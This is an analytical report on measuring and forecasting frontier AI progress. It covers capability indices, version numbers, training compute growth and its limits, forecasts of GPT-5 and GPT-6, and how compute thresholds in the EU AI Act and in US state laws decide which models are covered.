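Ranking the models by training compute puts 13 of these 28 pairs in the wrong order, about as many as the 14 expected by chance. Ranking them by release date gets only 3 wrong. Kimi K2.5 is in nearly half of the pairs that compute gets wrong, because it used the least compute and has the second-highest score. Errors in the compute estimates could explain a few of the others, such as the pair of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which are very close in both compute and score.

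Compute is a much better guide to capability when the developer, methods and date are the same. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in six sizes, and larger models take more compute to train on a similar amount of text. Scores rise with each step up in size, from 87.3 at half a billion parameters to 119.2 at 32 billion.

### How far apart the versions are

The GPT version numbers rank the models correctly, and they also reflect the gaps in capability better than one might expect. The score rose by 11.4 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, by 12.4 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and by 8.7 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 scored 48% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so its name described its capability almost exactly. This fits the view that OpenAI chose the name after seeing the results.

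The pattern does not hold for smaller steps in version number. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 differ by 0.4 in version number but by only 0.1 points in capability. GPT-5.2 was 3.7 points better than GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-5. In Lee's edition, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added about 4 points, roughly the same as the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

Comparing whole version steps further back is harder because the September edition has no score for GPT-3. Epoch AI had to use different benchmarks to measure the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because most tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score had stopped being useful before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini 99% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

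For each step, the researchers chose benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and that the older model did badly on. They found dramatic improvements in both cases, partly because tests the older model did badly on leave the most room for gains. They also measured gains in percentage points, which treats a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to a rise from 90% to 95%. On three of the tests, they had no score for the original GPT-4, so they compared GPT-5 with a later update of GPT-4, which probably understates the gain.

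METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, allows GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be compared without changing benchmarks. It grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so on a logarithmic scale the second step was 90% as large as the first. By central estimates, training compute rose 67-fold in the first step but only threefold in the second. People who expected GPT-5 to be a whole-number improvement were roughly right about its capability, but the usual reason for expecting this, a hundredfold increase in compute, no longer applied.

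The *Rosetta Stone* paper found a close relation between its capability scores and time horizons. Its formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points. The relation is only approximate. For the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the formula implies a 48-fold increase, about twice what METR measured.

### How fast the frontier is rising

In its September analysis, Epoch AI took the models that set a record on release and fitted one line to those without reasoning training and another to those with it. The first line rises by about 6 points a year, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the second by about 14 points a year, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. The second line also starts nearly 5 points above the first, a one-off gain equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

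Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gave somewhat different numbers, with rates of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. That puts the change several months before the first reasoning model. The analysis used scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain. Both analyses found that progress roughly doubled in speed, but the date of the change depends on how the trend lines are fitted.

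Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set the newest record with a score of 174. The September trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the model is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, but this moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's growing role in AI research could be speeding up progress, and that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

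### One acceleration for each company

The industry's trend in record capability may not show which company is setting the records. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, and OpenAI led for so long that its trend nearly matched the industry's. In this account, Anthropic had been improving somewhat faster than OpenAI before either change, so its later speed-up let it catch up and start setting the records.

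The September scores allow a rough check. The rates below come from the first and last model in each period, so they are sensitive to the choice of models.

| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 5.8 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3 |
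| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 22.4 |

These figures fit the argument well. OpenAI's rate rose steeply with reasoning models, while Anthropic's hardly changed until after Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. But the last row depends heavily on Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 had twelve days earlier. If the period ends with Opus 4.8 instead, the rate is 16.4 points a year, only slightly higher than before.

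METR had access to unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, based on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change in speed, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

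The cause of the acceleration matters more for the future than its exact rate. METR thinks AI's contribution to Anthropic's research probably explains most of it, in which case better models could speed it up further. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, the gain could be a one-time change. Both causes could also have contributed. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

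### Objections to the scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One more point on a benchmark can be a trivial gain or an enormous one, whereas one more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a thermometer. The ECI partly addresses this problem, because ten more ECI points always multiply the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 1.5 for WinoGrande. But that regularity follows from the curve the researchers chose, and equal changes in odds need not be equally useful.

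This objection does not affect the pair counts, which depend only on the order of the models, but it is a serious problem for claims about acceleration. The two trend lines barely overlap in score, so stretching the scale below about 136 by a factor of 2.3 would make them equally steep without changing any model's rank. Time horizons are better evidence of acceleration because they are measured in hours and minutes. Their growth also sped up in late 2024, but by only 40%, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

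*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends relying less on a single number and more on specific milestones, side-by-side sample outputs from two models, and how much people use the models or would pay for them. This evidence arrives later and is harder to collect, but it is generally more meaningful.

Saturation is a more practical problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so a better model could hardly score higher on either. New benchmarks help, but the *Rosetta Stone* paper warns that its estimates of their difficulty are probably too high at first, because few models have done well on them yet.

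The formula also has trouble with perfect scores, because its curve never quite reaches 100% and a model that answers everything correctly would need infinite capability. A scoring method can avoid this by treating 100% as a slightly lower number, but the result depends on which number is chosen, since 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises this problem with the method that Epoch AI adopted in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) defends the change as giving better-justified margins of error and direct comparisons between models. For example, it puts the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, which is more informative than a ranking alone.

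Developers also train models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration and found it in all but one, an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setting. The result could mean that progress was less general than the ECI implies, although there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

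A single score hides differences between subjects. Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, even though Astra's overall ECI was 2 points higher.

Checking a second index guards against some of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places, with GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. But this index's scores also change between editions, as when GPT-6 Astra went from 61.2 at launch to about 57 in November. Two indices can also miss the same weaknesses if both consist of tests that developers aim for. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard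 the organisation expects of an employee.

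## Forecasting the next model

People also use version numbers, compute and capability scores to predict when the next model will arrive, how much compute it will take and what it will be able to do. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a good test of these methods because their predictions are quite different and we know what happened.

Suppose someone made a forecast about GPT-5 in 2023, after GPT-4's release on 14 March. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by outside estimates. GPT-5 came out 29 months later, in August 2025.

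### Three forecasts of GPT-5

The simplest forecast extends the hundredfold rule. GPT-5 would use 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The rule doesn't give a release date, so the forecaster has to estimate one from the gaps between earlier releases. OpenAI took about 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 34 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The same gaps after GPT-4 would put GPT-5's release in June 2024 or January 2026.

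A forecast by compute starts from the growth of training runs. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The time needed for a hundredfold increase is:

years = ln(100) / ln(growth factor per year)

At fourfold annual growth, a hundredfold increase in training compute takes 3.3 years, which gives July 2026. Epoch AI raised its estimate of annual growth to four- to fivefold in 2024. At the fivefold rate, the increase takes 2.9 years, which gives January 2026. The uncertainty in 2023 was wider, because data from before GPT-3 supported anything from threefold to sevenfold growth. Those rates put the hundredfold model between July 2025 and May 2027.

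The same rates can predict compute on a given date. At these rates, compute would grow to 28 to 48 times GPT-4's over the 2.4 years to August 2025, reaching 5.9 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP.

The forecaster then adds efficiency gains. The best-known estimate in 2023, about threefold a year, came from image recognition, and applying it to language models was a guess. Combined with fourfold annual growth in raw compute, it makes effective compute grow 12-fold a year. By the same estimate, efficiency rose 22-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 while raw compute rose 67-fold, so effective compute grew about 1,450-fold. Another step of that size would take until February 2026. By August 2025, the forecaster would expect a 390-fold increase over GPT-4, or 82% of a full step on a logarithmic scale.

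A forecast by date predicts how capable the best model will be on a particular day, whatever its name. In 2023, neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon existed, so a forecaster would probably have extrapolated scores on a benchmark such as MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Continuing that rise in log-odds gives 97% for August 2025, where the test can hardly separate good models from very good ones.

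The ECI allows a better reconstruction, though it relies partly on hindsight. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, a forecast starting from GPT-4's score of 126 would reach 145 in August 2025 and would not reach GPT-5's actual score of 150 until March 2026.

| Forecast | Release of GPT-5 | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
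| By version number | June 2024 or January 2026 | 2.1 × 10^27 | A full step, like GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| By compute | January to July 2026 | 5.9 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 | 82% of a full step |
| By date | None, but the same capability by March 2026 | None | ECI of 145 |
| What happened | August 2025 | About 6.6 × 10^25 | 90% of a full step in METR's time horizon; ECI of 150 |

Both forecasts of GPT-5's training compute were far too high, the one from the version number by a factor of 32 and the one from the growth trend by a factor of 9 to 15. The trend was a good forecast of the largest training runs, but GPT-5 was not one of them. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and 5.2 × 10^26 for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimates for those models are 3.8 × 10^26 and 5.0 × 10^26. These estimates are rough, so the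 close match is partly luck.

All three forecasts were more accurate on capability. The forecast by compute came closest to METR's measure, but it assumed far more compute than OpenAI used. The forecast by version number was almost as close, although its prediction of "another step like the last one" is vague enough to be hard to get wrong. The forecast by date was a little low because reasoning models sped up progress in 2024. None of the three reliably predicted when OpenAI would use the name GPT-5. One case can't settle which method is best, but it suggests using a capability trend to predict capability and a compute trend only to predict the largest run.

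### How earlier forecasts fared

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a forecaster posted predictions for the model online. The forecaster assumed that it was trained on 2,000 to 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months, which gave a median of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18 times GPT-3's compute. The forecaster also assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, for which the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a loss of 1.87. The forecaster then used a straight line through earlier models' results to convert this loss into an MMLU score of about 79%.

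GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecaster described the forecast's error as about 8%, which is generous. A reader pointed out that the forecast implied GPT-4 would get about 21% of the questions wrong, when it got under 14% wrong. In log-odds, the forecast captured about three quarters of the improvement over GPT-3, which is still respectable for a prediction based only on public information.

The compute forecast was worse, at about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The hundredfold rule would have come closer than this careful estimate for GPT-4, since the actual increase was about 67-fold, but it failed badly for GPT-5. One good result is therefore weak evidence that a rule will hold next time.

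In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularised a forecasting method that adds the orders of magnitude expected from more compute to those expected from better algorithms, then compares the total with an earlier step between models. If compute grows fourfold a year (0.6 orders of magnitude) and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold (0.48), the total is just over one order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner treated changes such as letting a model reason at length as a third source of gains, which is harder to put on the same scale.

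The third source mattered most for GPT-5. Based on Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-5's compute, the first two sources add up to 1.6 orders of magnitude since GPT-4, compared with 3.2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A forecaster who knew GPT-5's true compute would therefore have expected about half the gain seen from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and would have predicted its capability less accurately than one who wrongly assumed that compute would keep growing. The method is a good way to organise a forecast, but the result depends on the third source, which nobody could estimate in advance.

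In March 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted, in a remark quoted by Willison, that the year since GPT-4 would prove the slowest for AI progress "for quite some time to come". He was right about the general direction. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to April 2024, a month after his remark.

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to run out of easy gains from reinforcement learning just as large new clusters came online. It also said that a shortage of good text or of reinforcement learning tasks could make the forecast wrong.

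No public figure for GPT-6 Astra's compute settles whether the forecast was correct. The best evidence is OpenAI's statement, reported by Axios, that Astra was built on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs. If "largest" means total compute, the forecast was correct, because GPT-4.5 was also an OpenAI model. It could instead mean the number of chips. Even then, 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would pass GPT-4.5's estimated compute in about 126 days, and chips twice as fast would do so in about 63. Frontier training runs often last that long, so the forecast was very probably right.

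Epoch AI's forecast would have been harder to score if Astra had used less compute. The forecast used "GPT-6" to mean OpenAI's next flagship, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6 first. Someone could have counted GPT-5.2 as the next flagship and perhaps declared the forecast wrong.

### Questions about names

Forecasting questions like "When will OpenAI release GPT-7?" are popular because anyone can check the answer in a minute, while a question about training compute may have no public answer for years. But when a model with a given name comes out depends partly on a marketing decision. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, a question about GPT-5's release date would have been settled in February 2025 instead of August, with the same technology.

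Traders betting on GPT-4's launch date reacted to news of a launch plan, although the public had already been using the model for weeks. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by an employee of the prediction market Manifold, recounts how people bet on the launch. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Many traders correctly suspected that it ran on GPT-4, but the market on that question stayed at 50–60%. The market on the launch date jumped on 9 March, when Andreas Braun of Microsoft Germany mentioned that the release was imminent.

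A better question measures what the asker wants to know. The table rewrites the GPT-7 question in three ways.

| Measure | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | When will Epoch AI first list a language model at 2 × 10^27 FLOP or more, with a "Confident" or "Likely" label? | A developer could pass this level without anyone being able to estimate it |
| Pretraining loss | When will OpenAI first report a base model with a loss of 0.70 or lower on the test text it used in November 2026? | OpenAI could change the text or stop publishing |
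| Capability | When will a publicly available OpenAI model first score at least 15 ECI points above GPT-6 Astra in the same edition of the index? | The answer depends partly on the reasoning settings tested |

The compute question uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP because that is 100 times GPT-4's compute, the amount many people once expected GPT-5 to use. This question is the hardest of the three to resolve because Epoch AI has no compute figure for most of the recent closed models.

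Forecasters could not ask the loss question until Pachocki published OpenAI's figures. It is useful because reasonable forecasters would disagree on the answer, which is about February 2027 if the rapid fall that Cotra and Denain measured since early 2026 continues, and spring 2028 if the loss returns to its older trend. The question should state whether an unreleased model counts, because a company can train a model to that loss months before releasing it.

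Most people asking about GPT-7 care about how capable it will be. The question uses the difference between two models' scores because Epoch AI's revisions can move every score. At the current pace of 14 points a year, the best score from any company rises 15 points in about 13 months. October 2027 is therefore a reasonable first guess for OpenAI, if it keeps up with the frontier.

Each forecasting question needs a deadline, such as 31 December 2027, so that it has a definite answer even if the event never occurs. It also needs rules for what happens if its source disappears and for whether a release to a small group of testers counts. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations before releasing it to paying subscribers.

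Someone who still wants to ask about a name can make the question conditional: "If OpenAI releases GPT-7 before 2029, will it score at least 15 points above GPT-6 Astra?" The forecaster can then give separate probabilities for the name and the capability, which a single date would combine.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 3.5-fold a year, calculated by multiplying growth in spending (about 2.6-fold a year) by growth in computing per dollar (about 1.35-fold a year).

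Longer training runs probably explain most of the gap. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4 gives 4.9, close to the higher estimate. Forecasters should therefore check whether a growth rate already includes longer runs before adjusting for them.

Fivefold annual growth describes past training runs better than current ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, nearly ten times as much as Grok 4's. No public estimate is close to that.

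OpenAI or another company may have done such a run without disclosing it. But growth may also have slowed, since Anthropic reached the top of the ECI in a year when most of its models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A forecast that starts from Grok 4 and applies fivefold growth should have a wide range, which could reasonably extend to a tenth of the central estimate.

### Limits in time, chips, money and power

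Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth soon. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If run length stops growing 1.4-fold a year, yearly growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

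The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs have. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A company's compute can grow faster than the supply for a while if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. As an illustration, it calculates that a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five if the two companies' compute grew fourfold a year and the world total grew threefold.

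Anthropic and OpenAI are both spending much more on compute each year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's quarterly compute spending had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Better chips have also raised performance per dollar by 49% a year since 2023.

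In 2024, power looked like the hardest limit, and some forecasters thought that fast scaling might end with GPT-5 because the next tenfold increase would need a site of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts that would take years to build. Companies have since shown that they can build gigawatt sites in about two years. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

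The computing power of single sites is growing more slowly than training compute used to. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a little more than doubling each year. To increase training compute much faster than that, developers would have to spread runs across several sites or give each run a larger share of a site.

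These numbers also show that the hundredfold rule does not hold for recent models. Two hundredfold increases over GPT-4 would put GPT-6's training compute at 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take all of Colossus 2 almost 13 years at 35% utilisation.

### Whether growth will slow

The main argument for a slowdown is financial. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. For that total to keep growing fourfold a year, investment would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips kept improving at their recent rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

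Epoch AI is more optimistic, writing on its trends page that growth in training compute, cost and data-centre power appears set to continue through 2030. The two views are hard to reconcile for the last years of the decade, unless AI transforms the economy by then. They conflict less over the next year or two, because the leading companies still have room to increase their share of the world's chips.

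AI developers can also give a larger share of their compute to a single run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run on 100,000 H100s would have used only 6% of them. Most of the rest are used for experiments and for serving customers, but OpenAI could move some of them to training if it expected a good return. In September 2025, Epoch AI said that scaling could "come back with a vengeance" because data centres had been growing faster than training runs.

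It therefore seems plausible that training compute will grow three- to fivefold a year until about 2028, but slower growth is the safer assumption after that. If training runs then grow only as fast as chip sales have since 2024, a hundredfold increase will take five years instead of three. Capabilities need not improve more slowly by the same amount, because companies can keep improving their methods without using more compute.

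## Setting and revising a legal compute threshold

Forecasters can pick whichever measure suits their question, but a law has to specify in advance which models it covers. The EU, California and New York all use training compute for this, and none of them uses version numbers.

### Why laws count operations

A developer can change a model's version number without changing the model. If a law had covered every model numbered 6 or higher, OpenAI could have avoided it by releasing GPT-6 Astra as GPT-5.7. The law would not have covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though it is one of the top two models on the ECI. By contrast, a developer who cuts training compute to avoid a law usually gives up some capability.

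*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists six useful properties of training compute. It tends to rise with performance, no developer can train a model without it, and people can calculate it objectively. Developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. It is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers.

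Knowing the figure early is probably the most important of these. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, estimates that a developer can be reasonably certain one to three weeks before the main pretraining run begins that it will cross a threshold. Training then typically takes two to six months. A regulator can use that time to prepare, although nobody can test the model yet.

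Reported training compute is hard to verify in practice. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report two estimates, one based on the chips used and training time, and the other on the number of parameters and training tokens, so that regulators can look for discrepancies. Regulators could also ask cloud companies for records, but it is unclear whether EU law lets them demand these. Another suggestion is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but this would flag many honest developers because some models are far more efficient than others.

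### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Helps decide which models count as general-purpose | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Adds duties for the most capable models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Defines a frontier model | Enacted |
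| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Defines a frontier model | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Required reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Defined models subject to export controls | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's higher threshold, is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model isn't that capable, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

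The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones or has a comparable impact. It can make this designation on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must also adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary.

These rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It soon sent developers its first formal requests, which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates to 24 August 2026.

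The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed only the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4.5 therefore has two years longer than GPT-5, which came out a few days after the cut-off.

According to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, the two state laws require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish risk assessments. Neither law has an explicit equivalent of the EU's designation power. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which also used a compute threshold.

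The United States has no federal threshold in force. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. The technology investor David Sacks objected that the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and prefers a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised changes. Both complaints could be right, because a threshold determines how many developers a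 law covers, not how much the law requires of them.

### Which operations the EU counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for pretraining and fine-tuning, and presumably also for generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act.

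| Developers must count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| All training that directly changes the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they throw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing models whose parameters they combine into the new one | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
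| | Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research that only teaches the staff something, including failed experiments |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 samples counts. The rule on teacher models keeps many distilled models below 10^25 FLOP, including the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

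Under the guidelines, developers may use either of the two usual methods of estimation, and their estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This margin of error is still far smaller than that of outside estimates of closed models. Every operation counts equally, whether the chip uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

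Some of these choices were far from obvious. Suppose a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule adds up their training compute, and the total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest model's compute, which is below the threshold, arguing that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They admitted that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, so the Commission's choice seems safer.

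Every exemption also gives developers a reason to change how they work. For example, a developer might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but if the developer publishes the data, only the training compute counts. Publishing would also give valuable data to its competitors. Other exemptions have smaller drawbacks. A developer could, for instance, put more compute into training a reward model without adding to the legal total.

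### How many models the thresholds catch

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 probably used less, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they had reached that threshold. The list appears to end in mid-2025, so the number of models at or above it today is certainly higher.

Even the list of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small error could move them across the threshold. Ten are labelled speculative, and most of those have no figure, only a judgement that such a capable model from a company with so many chips must have used enough compute to reach the threshold.

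The number of models with legal duties is also different, because the EU does not regulate models available only in other countries. It is unclear whether video generators such as Sora, which is on the list, count as general-purpose models.

Researchers have forecast how quickly the number of models above a compute threshold will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, then divided that amount among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

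| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. Both forecasts probably undercount smaller models, because they rely on a database of notable models. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models. Erben and colleagues' forecast for 10^25 FLOP is much less certain, with bounds between 25 and 2,007 models for dates up to August 2026.

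Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by a date that is now close. Its current estimates put GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 above that level, and an older estimate also put Claude Opus 4 there. Many recent closed models have no estimate, so the true number could be much higher. But Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the cautious scenario of ten models look more likely than the central scenario of about 30.

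In all the forecasts, a fixed threshold catches more new models every year, because models that once needed the world's largest cluster become routine to train. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, avoids this. Kumar and Manning expect that threshold to catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This fits the view of Erben and colleagues that thresholds are best at picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close attention.

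### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

A threshold also loses its meaning as algorithmic efficiency improves. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the time until a developer can get the same capability with a tenth of the compute is:

years = ln(10) / ln(g)

If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in 2.1 years. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below 10^25. The table shows how much this period depends on the rate of improvement.

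| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed after three years to match a 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 times, Scher's median for catching up with older models | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

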